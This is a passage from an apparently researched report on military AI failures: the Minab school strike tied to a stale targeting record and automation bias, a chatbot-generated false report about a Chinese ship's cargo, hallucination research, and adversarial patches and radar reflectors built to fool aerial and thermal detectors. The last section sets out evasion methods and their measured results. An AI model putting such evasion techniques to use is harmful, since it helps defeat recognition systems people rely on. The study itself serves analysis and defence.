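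Within this system, Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, scanned documents and summarised the relevant ones. The guest in an NPR interview, reposted in Stealth Edit Watch's *NPR Removes Mention of Bloomberg Journalist's Role*, had heard that such models could help with every step towards approving a target except the approval itself, and could also help match weapons to targets.

Accounts differ on how much Claude contributed to the choice of targets. It suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The New York Times says it does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The disagreement may be partly about wording, because a program that ranks sites from an existing list can produce 1,000 suggestions without finding any new ones.

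The Minab compound was probably already on a target list. Albergotti explains that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, while fixed bases normally come from a list that CENTCOM has compiled over decades and military lawyers examine. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven then included the school site among those it recommended for the first day. Both accounts could be true if people had listed the site years earlier and the software raised its priority.

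Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads CENTCOM, said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. US doctrine also makes commanders and planners responsible for distinguishing military sites from civilian ones.

### How a school remained a military target

The school building was part of the naval compound until a new wall separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images examined by The New York Times show that the watchtowers were removed, three public entrances were opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. Google Earth showed a play area by 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The school also had a website and had been online for years (The Business Standard, *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*). But it was less than 100 yards from a base that the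 United States intended to hit.

In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and noted them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Other staff reviewed the building several times in later years, but none updated the database, people familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times.

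Targeting officials were also using imagery that nobody had updated for seven years. It would date from about 2019, when the wall, the entrances and the play area were already there, so if the dates are right, even the old pictures showed signs of a school. The label "military" must have been older than the pictures, and either nobody compared the two or whoever did saw nothing wrong. Newer pictures alone might not have helped, although the old imagery is usually given as a cause of the error.

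The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies military target data, passed the site to CENTCOM with the old label, and officers there used the data to create coordinates for the strike. When DIA data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to check it against imagery or other data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. In March, investigators could not yet explain why this check had not happened. The New York Times also reported that Iran's navy had historically been a lower priority for DIA than Iran's missiles, China and North Korea.

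The administration ordered an overwhelming opening assault, and after diplomatic talks collapsed, staff had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets, according to The New Indian Express's account of Bloomberg's investigation. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeteers (people who prepare targets), lawyers and commanders all looked at the site and remained highly confident that it was a military site. CENTCOM's team for preventing civilian harm might have questioned that label, but cuts had reduced it from ten people to one, and the team did not review the school.

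So many reviewers could miss the same mistake if they all relied on the same record. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 50 per cent chance of spotting a wrong label. If they work independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.5^5, or about 3 per cent. If they all rely on the same record and check nothing else, the chance stays at 50 per cent. A lawyer working from that record, for example, could correctly judge whether it is lawful to bomb a naval base without finding out that the target is not one.

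Software that compares old and new satellite images could have shown the changes. But the military experts Albergotti interviewed said reviewers normally request such a comparison after they notice an anomaly. Anyone who trusted the record therefore had little reason to request one.

### The old database and an optional check

The official database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and often depends on people typing in updates. It holds both the national target lists and the no-strike lists, which name places such as schools and hospitals that forces must not attack. A wrong entry can therefore put a school on a target list and keep it off the no-strike list.

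GAO described MIDB in 2020 as having "long-standing deficiencies" and being "unable to meet current needs". Its planned successor, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), will automate more of the updating. Both systems are now running, but the full move to MARS is years late. The Pentagon still treats MIDB as the authoritative source in a targeting doctrine it revised in April 2026, after the strike. In the same document, it acknowledges that "no single interoperable solution has emerged" for the many systems that targeting staff use, according to the Los Angeles Times.

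Keeping the records current by hand takes a lot of work. In the mid-2010s some data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, the intelligence agencies began updating their records on several thousand targets there, using new satellite pictures and other sources. Updating the critical information took more than a year. Staff preparing for Iran could not have repeated that effort in a few days, so they needed a way to pick out the riskiest records.

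One existing procedure, target vetting, might have done so. In vetting, officials assess the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, examine new imagery and consider any disagreement about what the site is. Under joint doctrine, vetting is an "optional process" that the commander may start once the target list is ready. It may be optional because a mobile launcher could be gone before a full review ends, but that reason does not apply to a building that has stood in the same place for more than a decade. One former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip vetting for the opening day of a campaign. CENTCOM reviewed targets beforehand, but it remains unclear whether it used the formal procedure, according to The Decoder.

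Even vetting might have failed here, because the disagreement about the school was in a tool that did not feed MIDB. An official who checked only MIDB would not have seen it.

### The dispute over the cause

The investigators reportedly blame flawed intelligence, dated imagery and overreliance on AI. Some CENTCOM personnel expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, officials told Bloomberg, according to Hindustan Times. If so, they may have skipped checks they would otherwise have made.

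Former military officials who spoke to Albergotti blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. They said analysts missed visible changes and public information, or failed to add them to the database. In their view, better use of AI might have prevented the strike, since even an internet search could have turned up the school. Officials also told The New York Times in March that new technology was an unlikely cause. A similar failure in 1999, before the Maven Smart System existed, gives this view some support. American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after outdated maps and poor intelligence work led the CIA to give the military wrong data, and planners assumed the CIA had verified the site.

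Palantir says it is not responsible for the data its software uses or for spotting faults in that data. It also says that nothing shows its software caused the error, according to Hindustan Times. After the strike became public, the company built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. This suggests that Palantir was able to build the kind of check that staff had expected but had not yet supplied it. It doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective, because Palantir may never have promised that feature.

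Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was Project Maven's founding director, thinks a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He says the targeting career field declined during two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people for it. A shortage of experts would make the human errors more likely and a commander more inclined to rely on software.

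The three positions overlap more than the headlines suggest. The old label clearly came first, and people were responsible for it. The open question is whether Maven made them less likely to catch it. Several facts that the Pentagon probably holds would help to answer this:

- The system's logs would show whether the site was already on an approved list when Maven recommended it, and whether the recommendation changed its priority. If planners had already scheduled the strike, the software's ranking mattered little.
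- Screenshots or a reconstruction would show whether users could see the age of the label. A clear date that everyone ignored would point towards the reviewers, and a hidden one towards the design.
- Training materials and contracts would show whether anyone had told users that Maven checked for stale records.
- Review records would show how long each person spent on the site and whether anyone opened newer imagery. Investigators could compare these habits with those of staff who prepared similar targets without Maven.
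- An audit of the other targets from the first day would show how many had outdated labels. If there were dozens and reviewers caught nearly all of them, Minab was a rare lapse. If they caught few, the process was unsafe and the other sites happened to be empty or still military.

The last comparison would help most to prevent another such strike, because the first four facts concern a single target. There is now fairly good public evidence that the error began with a bad record. The claim about overreliance is less certain because it rests on unnamed officials' descriptions of an unpublished inquiry.

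### How many minutes a reviewer gets

Speed would matter even if Maven worked exactly as Palantir intended. Twenty reviewer posts staffed round the clock would supply 20 × 24 × 60 = 28,800 minutes of work a day.

| Targets per day | Minutes of review for each |
|---|---|
| 100 | 288 |
| 1,000 | 29 |
| 5,000 | just under 6 |

Twenty-nine minutes may be enough to open a recent satellite picture, compare it with an older one and search a map. But if five specialists must each examine the target, each has less than six minutes. With 5,000 targets, each specialist has about 70 seconds. To spend a full hour on each of 1,000 targets, the command would need about 42 posts, with four or five people per post to cover all the shifts.

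These illustrative numbers assume staff had one day to assess the opening targets, when they reportedly had more than one. Over three days, the same 20 posts would have had about 86 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. But software can lengthen the list faster than the military can train reviewers. Critics at a September hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may outpace human checks (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). More time also helps only if reviewers use it to check sources other than the original record.

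### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias has a long experimental record. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) asked students to watch instruments in a simulated flight task. Some students also had an automated aid that was highly reliable but sometimes failed to announce an event. When it did, they responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, while students without the aid responded correctly to the same events 97 per cent of the time, even though both groups could see the instruments. This resembles the claim that staff in the Minab case took the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound.

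*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft in a security task. They could change their answers after receiving advice, which the researchers attributed to either a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If soldiers behave similarly, a brief introductory course on AI could increase automation bias, and the military should measure the course's effect before requiring it for everyone.

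In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues had participants identify briefly displayed targets as enemies or civilians and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, so its advice contained no information about the targets. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decisions in most cases, which substantially reduced their accuracy.

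These participants were students and members of the public, and nobody would die if they were wrong. A professional targeteer may be more careful, or more used to trusting the system. The experiments also presented a wrong answer or no warning about something participants could see, whereas the Minab reviewers would have had to look for newer evidence. The results make overreliance at CENTCOM plausible but don't show how much it contributed to the strike.

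### Labels for age and source

The simplest remedy is to attach a source and a date of last observation to each claim in a record. If a clerk corrects the spelling of a site's name in 2025, the date of that edit would make the record look current even though nobody has checked the building since 2012. The label "military" needs its own date, separate from the date of the latest photograph, because the two seem to have been years apart at Minab.

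Source labels prevent reviewers from counting one piece of evidence several times. If a map, a briefing slide and a Maven entry all copied the same line from MIDB, the software should show them as one source, not three. It should also show a remark like the analyst's in 2019 beside the label as an open disagreement, and block approval until a named person resolves it.

Researchers would then have to find out how quickly records go wrong. If a share c of sites changes use each year, the chance that a record is still right after t years without a check is roughly

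(1 − c)^t

With c at 1 per cent, about 90 per cent of ten-year-old records would still be right, but a list of 1,000 such records would contain about 96 wrong ones. The real rate surely varies between sites such as an airfield and an office building in a growing town. Analysts could estimate it by choosing records at random, checking them against new imagery and counting the changes. The military could then set an expiry date for each type of site and use its limited checking time on the records most likely to be wrong.

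### Checks against civilian data

Some targeting experts want software to compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps and pass any mismatch to a person. The Pentagon introduced an effort of this kind in June 2026, using AI agents. At Minab, a search of maps, business listings and school websites would probably have found such a mismatch.

Such a check would also raise false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets have become civilian sites, and the check flags 8 of them along with 10 per cent of the other 990. Reviewers get 107 flags. If they spend two hours on each, they use 214 of the 480 hours that 20 posts supply in a day, which leaves about 18 minutes for each remaining target. Most of the effort then goes to the targets where a mistake is most likely. But the check misses two civilian sites, and reviewers may examine those less carefully because the software didn't flag them.

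Researchers need to measure the real detection rate in places where public maps are poor. A village school may have no website, so the absence of a match should never count as evidence that a site is military. Because an enemy could also mark a barracks as a school on a public map, a match should lead to a closer look at imagery and other sources, and a person should make the decision. The military should download map data for whole regions in advance and search it on its own network, because sending each target's coordinates to a commercial map service would disclose the target list.

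### Testing whether users catch planted errors

Dates and warnings help only if people act on them. Researchers can test whether they do by planting errors in exercises. They could give experienced targeteers several hundred realistic files, a few of which still label a school or clinic as a military site. Participants would be randomly assigned to different versions of the interface. One version might show only the recommendation, another might show the age of the evidence, and a third might hide the existing label until the reviewer has described the site from a recent picture. The researchers would also vary the time allowed, for example between 29 minutes and 6 minutes.

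The main results would be the share of planted errors that users catch and the share of sound targets they wrongly reject. Small trials would give imprecise estimates. If users catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be between about 36 and 81 per cent. If they catch 120 of 200, the range narrows to about 53 to 67 per cent. Planted errors must also be rare, because people who see one in every ten files will search harder than people who see one in a thousand.

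A natural first trial would compare reviewers with and without Palantir's new re-review tools, and include some errors that the tools are known to miss. If reviewers with the tools catch more errors overall but fewer of the ones the tools miss, the military would know which checks people still have to make themselves.

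## The Chinese cargo ship: a false intelligence report written with a chatbot

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a US intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The claim was false and came from a chatbot, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), the CNN story that revealed the episode on 18 September. CNN relied on four unnamed people familiar with the episode. By their account, the chatbot itself produced the error, unlike at Minab, where the error began in an old database. Nobody has reported enemy interference, so this was an accuracy failure.

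### From a cargo list to a boarding party

An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military, according to Schuler (2026), *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*.

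Commanders began preparing to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air. Officials then looked more closely at the intelligence, found the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. One source said the episode "almost started a war". That is a judgement about how China might have responded, since the sources described a plan only to board the ship.

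CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the analyst used a commercial or a government chatbot. The type of chatbot may not matter much, since a former senior official described the internal tools as "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

It is also unclear how the chatbot went wrong. It may have invented the link to nuclear weapons, or misread an ambiguous entry, since goods such as vacuum pumps have both ordinary and nuclear uses. Or it may have repeated a false claim from one of its sources, which would not strictly be a hallucination. Most press accounts call the error a hallucination, but they all retell CNN's story, so they do not independently confirm it.

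### The response in Washington and China

Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, the headquarters in Hawaii where the intelligence on the manifest originated, answered CNN's questions. Central Command did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

By 20 September three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had written to the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence. They asked for inspectors general, the departments' internal watchdogs, to investigate both the ship episode and the Minab strike. According to the news agency Report, they also asked that the watchdogs have access to any similar cases that had not become public. The letter refers to "potential AI-hallucination" and cites press reports, and the material the senators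 released does not independently establish either failure, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. No resulting findings have been made public.

China's state-run Global Times published reactions from academics in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026). Shen Yi of Fudan University said that AI's advantages for military intelligence become risks when speed takes priority over verification.

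### Why language models hallucinate

A language model writes by repeatedly calculating how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far, and choosing one. Suppose the text so far is "The ship is carrying", and the model gives the ending "industrial pumps" a probability of 45 per cent, "machine parts" 30 per cent and "nuclear components" 25 per cent. Many chatbots choose partly at random, in proportion to these figures, so about one run in four would name nuclear components. That sentence would read as smoothly as the other two, and the reader would not see the percentages.

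In the training text, articles about Iran, China and suspicious cargo often mention nuclear programmes, so the chatbot is more likely to mention them too, whatever the ship is carrying. No step in this basic process checks the finished sentence against the actual cargo.

Some facts also have no pattern to learn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses birthdays as an example. A model can learn spelling rules from millions of examples, but it cannot work out a stranger's date of birth from their name. The paper argues that if 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once in the training text, a model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. A ship's current cargo is harder, because it does not appear in the training text at all.

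Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing, but the usual scoring discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, so developers who select models for high scores end up with ones that guess.

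Kalai and colleagues propose taking points away for wrong answers. If t is the confidence that users require, a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. At a required confidence of 90 per cent, the cost is 9 points, and a model with probability p of being right can expect

p − 9(1 − p)

points for answering. This is positive only when p is above 0.9, so below that level the model does better by abstaining.

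### What searching documents adds

Many chatbots search a collection of documents before answering, a method known as retrieval. The software splits the documents into short passages, finds those closest in meaning to the question and gives them to the model along with the question. The model can then copy a ship's cargo from a manifest instead of generating a plausible one. The analyst's chatbot drew on intelligence in government databases, so it probably used retrieval or something similar.

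The search may still return the manifest from an earlier voyage, or from another ship with a similar name. If the right document is missing, the model receives the closest matches anyway and may answer from those. The model can also combine two accurate passages into a conclusion that neither supports. For example, if one passage records that a ship loaded pumps in a certain port, and another that a nuclear supplier uses the same port, the model could write that the ship is carrying the supplier's pumps.

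Legal research is a useful comparison because lawyers also need answers tied to documents. Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put more than 200 questions to commercial tools that retrieve cases and statutes. The tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 per cent of the questions, although some of their makers had advertised them as free of hallucinations. They still did better than GPT-4, a general-purpose model working without retrieval. Suppliers have since updated such tools, so the rates are out of date, but the test still shows military buyers that a tool with access to the right documents can give wrong answers.

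### How the standard format hid the doubt

The analyst's second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. American analytic standards require intelligence products to describe the quality of their sources, express uncertainty and separate evidence from judgement. Experienced readers look at these parts first. For example, a claim based on one intercepted call deserves less trust than one based on a call, a photograph and a port record.

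A language model can fill in the same format without doing the same work. Suppose the chatbot first wrote, "The listed equipment could be consistent with a nuclear programme, although other uses are possible." If it is then asked for a brief report in the house style, it may write, "The vessel is transporting components of a nuclear weapons programme." The second sentence is shorter and sounds more professional, but it leaves out the other possible uses. If the template has a field for confidence, the model can write "high" just because that word often appears in such fields.

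Nobody has published the chatbot's first answer, so it may not have expressed any doubts that were later removed. Even if it expressed none, a raw chat transcript would have shown commanders that the claim came from a chatbot. Schuler notes that the familiar format apparently made the analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

### How often models hallucinate

A hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing the task it was measured on. HalluLens, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) that Bang and colleagues published in April 2025, contains several tasks. In one, the model answers short factual questions drawn from Wikipedia pages. In another, it gets questions about invented things, such as fake medicines and companies, and should respond that they are unknown.

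*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that leading models hallucinated on roughly 27 to 85 per cent of the short questions and invented answers about non-existent things up to 94 per cent of the time. The HalluLens benchmark calculates the first range only from the questions that a model tried to answer. Llama 3.1 405B, which had the 27 per cent rate, declined to answer more than half of the short questions.

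The table counts all the questions, including those a model declined to answer. It also includes two models that OpenAI compared in 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of short questions chosen partly because an earlier model got them wrong.

| Model | Test | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | HalluLens | 53% | 43% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | HalluLens | 32% | 12% | 57% |
| o4-mini | SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 1% |
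| GPT-5-thinking-mini | SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 52% |

On SimpleQA, the newer model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, gave about a third as many wrong answers as o4-mini and almost as many right ones, but a ranking by right answers alone would have put o4-mini first. All four models answered from memory, without searching documents, and all four are now old. The Maritime Executive is probably right that the newest models invent less, though they still make mistakes. These figures don't measure the error rate of the analyst's tool, which worked from documents and answered a different kind of question.

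NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested 11 chatbots in June 2025 to see how often they repeated false claims then spreading online. Of the 330 responses, 28 per cent contained false information, 12 per cent gave no answer and 60 per cent corrected the claim. The most widely repeated falsehood was that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown into Iran. No evidence links that rumour to the ship, but the example shows that a tool that mixes open and secret sources can bring a false story about China and Iran into a classified report without inventing anything.

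### Ten claims in one report

Even a low error rate becomes a problem in a long document. If a report makes ten independent claims and each is 97 per cent likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is

0.97^10 ≈ 0.74

or 74 per cent. About one report in four would contain at least one mistake. With 30 claims, only 40 per cent of reports would be free of mistakes. For ten-claim reports to be entirely right 95 per cent of the time, each claim would have to be about 99.5 per cent reliable.

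Real mistakes are often related. If all ten claims depend on how the chatbot read one passage, they may all be right or all be wrong, and the share of faultless reports could be as high as 97 per cent. But the bad reports would be worse, because every sentence in them would support the same error. Claims also differ in importance. A wrong tonnage would hardly have mattered in the ship report, but the claim about the cargo nearly led armed troops to board a Chinese ship.

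### Linking and checking each claim

One remedy is to link every claim to the passage it came from. If the sentence about nuclear components had carried a link to the manifest, a reader could have opened it and read the entry. But the linked passage must support the claim. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people check the citations of four AI search services. Citations fully supported only 51.5 per cent of the sentences in the answers, and about a quarter of the citations did not support the sentence they accompanied. These were early products, but a developer can repeat the test on a current tool in a few days.

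Secrecy can make sources harder to check than they are in web search. A commander may be cleared to read the finished report but not the intercepted call behind it, and so be unable to open the link to it. The system would then need to name someone with access who has read the passage and confirmed that it supports the claim.

Software can do part of this checking. It splits a report into single claims, searches for evidence on each, and uses a model to classify the evidence as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, tested such a checker using Google Search. Its verdicts matched those of human checkers on 72 per cent of about 16,000 claims. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and judged the software right in 76.

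Those were mostly facts that anyone could look up. There may be no second source on a ship's secret cargo, and the most useful result is then "no evidence found". A checker also needs some independence from the writer, because a model that both writes and checks a report may misread the same passage twice.

Suppose 100 reports contain ten claims each, and 30 of the 1,000 claims are false. A checker flags 80 per cent of the false claims and 5 per cent of the true ones. People then examine about 73 flagged claims, of which 24 are false. If they resolve every flag correctly, six false claims remain, and the share of reports without errors rises from 74 to about 94 per cent. These detection rates are invented, but a checker, like a weak image detector, can save work even when two in three flags are false alarms.

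### Models that decline to answer or show doubt

With a model that abstains, the analyst would have learned that the documents did not identify the cargo. The SimpleQA comparison suggests that developers can make models abstain far more often while losing few right answers. Llama's results on HalluLens show the danger of too much abstention, since analysts may switch from a tool that declines more than half of all questions to one that always answers. The right level of abstention depends on the use. An analyst looking for leads can tolerate guesses marked as guesses, but a report that could lead to a boarding needs a much stricter threshold for answering.

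Abstention requires some measure of uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, ask a model the same question several times and group the answers by meaning, so that "pumps" and "pumping equipment" count as one answer. They then calculate the entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If 20 attempts at the ship question gave pumps 9 times, machine parts 6 times and nuclear components 5 times, H would be 1.07, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three groups. If all 20 answers agreed, H would be 0. In their experiments this measure predicted wrong answers better than simpler measures of the model's confidence did.

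Asking 20 times takes more computing, but that costs far less than sending up aircraft. The method's main weakness is that it detects only inconsistent answers. If a false document led the chatbot to name the same wrong cargo every time, the entropy would be zero. Analysts would still need the links to sources to discover that every answer came from one document.

### Marking text that AI has written

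Commanders apparently did not know that a chatbot had identified the cargo until officials examined the report. A label could have made this clear at once. But if analysts use AI for most documents, a general notice that "AI assisted with this report" will soon appear on nearly everything, and readers will ignore it. The label should show whether AI supplied a conclusion or only corrected grammar or layout, and appear beside the sentence concerned.

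The software has to record this while the analyst works. Programs that try to recognise AI-written text afterwards miss some of it and wrongly flag some human writing, and intelligence reports are especially difficult for them because human authors also write in a fixed style. The software's record would miss text that someone copied from another chatbot, so the analyst would have to declare that separately.

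Researchers do not yet know whether such labels would change decisions. A trial like the one with planted errors in target files could compare reports with no label, a general notice or a label on each claim, and count how many officers ask to see the source before ordering an operation.

### Was this user error?

One could argue that the fault lies with an analyst who passed on the chatbot's answer unchecked, since chatbots are known to give false answers. The Maritime Executive notes that companies using AI hold the person who delivers the work accountable for it. The risk was also public knowledge by 2024, when Fortune's *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* reported that the agencies thought the technology should be treated like a "crazy, drunk friend". People caught the mistake by reading the underlying intelligence, without new software.

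Much of this is right, since a link to a source helps only if the analyst opens it, and the check that stopped the operation could have taken place before the report went out. But blaming one analyst doesn't explain why the report passed everyone else who read it before the aircraft took off. CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before. According to Ynetnews, US officials said that different parts of the military use different tools under inconsistent instructions, with no single set of rules for verifying AI output. Veteran intelligence officials also told CNN that the technology increases the pressure to publish quickly and that younger analysts may trust it more.

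Warnings alone are a weak defence against this. According to Defense One, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School found in January 2026 that people using language models spend less and less time checking the results, and rely on them even when they know the results are wrong. This agrees with the earlier experiments on automation bias. The Pentagon wants to put AI in the hands of about three million people, so even if only a small share skipped the check, that would be a large number of people.

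An analyst under pressure may skip checking the manifest if finding it takes an hour, but a link to it would cut that to a minute or two. The command could also require a second person to read the source of any AI-assisted claim that might trigger the use of force before the claim is circulated. As at Minab, an inquiry should find out what the user saw on the screen. If the chatbot gave only a fluent paragraph with no sources, the analyst should still have checked, but the next analyst using the same tool will probably make the same mistake.

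## Painted patterns and decoys: attacks on image recognition in the laboratory and the field

The first three cases were accuracy failures, but an enemy who knows that software is looking for his vehicles also has good reason to try to fool it. One option is an evasion attack, which changes what the camera receives, for example by laying a printed sheet on a vehicle's roof. Researchers have made detectors miss real cars this way, but they usually knew the detector's inner workings, and an army at war often would not.

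### The attacker's problem

Suppose an army wants to hide its missile launchers from a drone. In mathematical terms, it looks for

max over δ in Δ of E[ L( f( t(x + δ) ), y ) ]

- x is the original picture of the scene, stored as a grid of numbers, and y is the correct answer, "there is a launcher here".
- δ is the change the attacker makes, and Δ is the set of changes open to him. A hacker inside the video feed could alter any pixel. Soldiers with paint can alter only the launcher, and only to colours that paint or a printer can produce.
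- t is one set of viewing conditions, such as a height, an angle and a level of light.
- f is the detector, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the detector's answer moves away from y.
- E is the average over all the viewing conditions, weighted by how likely each one is.

The average matters because the army has to choose the launcher's paint before it knows the light in which a drone will see it. Suppose sun and shade are equally likely. One pattern lowers the detector's confidence to 5 per cent in sun but leaves it at 90 per cent in shade, an average of 47.5 per cent. Another lowers it to 30 per cent in both. The second pattern works less well in sun, but its average is lower and it keeps the detector's confidence below a 50 per cent threshold in both conditions.

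Training adjusts the model's parameters, but the attacker keeps them fixed and changes the picture to increase the error. This requires access to the parameters or to a similar substitute model.

### From aircraft on a screen to cars in a street

An early military example came from the Dutch research organisation TNO and the Dutch defence ministry. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) designed patches to hide aircraft from YOLOv2, which belongs to a widely used family of detectors. They used 2,200 satellite and aerial pictures to design the patches and 850 others to test them. For comparison, they tried patches of random coloured noise, which stood in for a camouflage net.

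The table gives the detector's average precision, a score that combines precision and recall across all confidence thresholds. The researchers treated the detector's answers on the unaltered pictures as correct, so its score without a patch is 100 per cent by definition.

| Patch | Random noise | Optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Large, on the aircraft | 52.3% | 5.6% |
| Small, on the aircraft | 94.0% | 37.8% |
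| Large, beside the aircraft | 99.0% | 83.3% |

The large patch covered only 4 per cent of the box around the aircraft, and the small one 1 per cent. About half of the large patch's effect came from simply covering part of the aircraft, whatever the pattern. The small patch gives better evidence that the optimised pattern itself works, because noise of the same size had little effect. However, Adhikari and colleagues only pasted the patches into pictures and never printed one.

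In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), a team in Adelaide, printed adversarial patterns on paper and put the sheets on and around three real cars. They filmed the cars from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. They had complete knowledge of the detector, a version of YOLOv3, and measured its objectness score, which is its confidence that a box contains an object.

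On the street, the roof sheets reduced the average score to between 20 and 34 per cent of its usual value, depending on the car, the light and whether the car was moving. In the car park the results varied more, with the three cars scoring 21, 51 and 75 per cent of normal. If a car normally scores 0.9, 75 per cent of that is about 0.67, which is above the common threshold of 0.5, so the detector would usually still have found it.

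These outdoor trials had no printed sheets of random colours for comparison. In the digital tests, random patterns on the roof cut scores by 29 per cent in the street and 51 per cent in the car park, so some of the outdoor effect may have come from just covering the roof. The team filmed thousands of frames, but of only three cars in two places.

The trials also showed that digital tests do not reliably predict how well an attack works outdoors. Strips laid on the ground around a car did better than roof sheets in the digital tests but worse outdoors. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, got the same digital ranking in new tests. They suggest that roof sheets did better outdoors because a sheet moves with the car and stays visible, while a small change of angle or position disrupts the arrangement of car and strips. Their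 outdoor figures come from the Adelaide trials, so the evidence for the reversal is still limited to one set of trials.

The most recent test of a printed pattern used the same street. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, assumed that the attacker has similar pictures of the street and the public model from which the defender built his detector, but doesn't know how the defender modified that model. A printed roof patch reduced the public model's average confidence from 0.83 to 0.01. The team also retrained a detector on 780 pictures of the street, and the patch reduced its average confidence from 0.96 to 0.38. This detector's scores varied so widely that it must still have found the car in some frames.

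### Infrared and radar

Military drones often carry infrared (thermal) cameras. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) explains that a pattern that works through reflected light does not carry over directly to infrared, but colour can still affect heat. *CDUPatch* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by the Chinese Academy of Military Science, uses the fact that black surfaces absorb about 90 per cent of sunlight and white ones about 20 per cent. A coloured board in the sun shows one pattern to an ordinary camera and a related pattern to a thermal one, and the researchers designed the two together.

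In digital tests on one set of drone pictures, the patches suppressed 58 to 70 per cent of detections by the detectors they were designed for, and 45 to 57 per cent by other detectors. The researchers had trained all these detectors on the same collections of pictures, so the other detectors differed less from the targeted ones than an enemy's would. Outdoors, a board 1.2 metres wide on a car roof worked at distances from about 10 to 100 metres. Small attack drones operate within that range, but many surveillance aircraft fly far higher. The heat pattern also depends on sunlight. According to the paper's formula for surface temperature, boards of every colour would settle at air temperature at night.

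Most earlier infrared attacks used fixed patterns. *AdvDyn* (2026) proposes panels that use electricity to change how strongly a surface gives off heat, without warming or cooling it, so that the pattern could adapt to its surroundings.

Attacks on imaging radar are at an earlier stage. Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture from microwave echoes collected along the path of an aircraft or satellite, so it works at night and through cloud. People find the pictures hard to read, so armies depend more on software to interpret them. The attacker's usual tool is a corner reflector, a set of metal plates that sends a strong echo back towards the radar.

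Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulated reflectors on and around a target without assuming that the attacker knows which direction the radar will view it from. Four reflectors fooled one recognition model 69.1 per cent of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of the model. The researchers note that nobody had yet physically demonstrated such an attack against this kind of radar.

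### Plain camouflage and decoys

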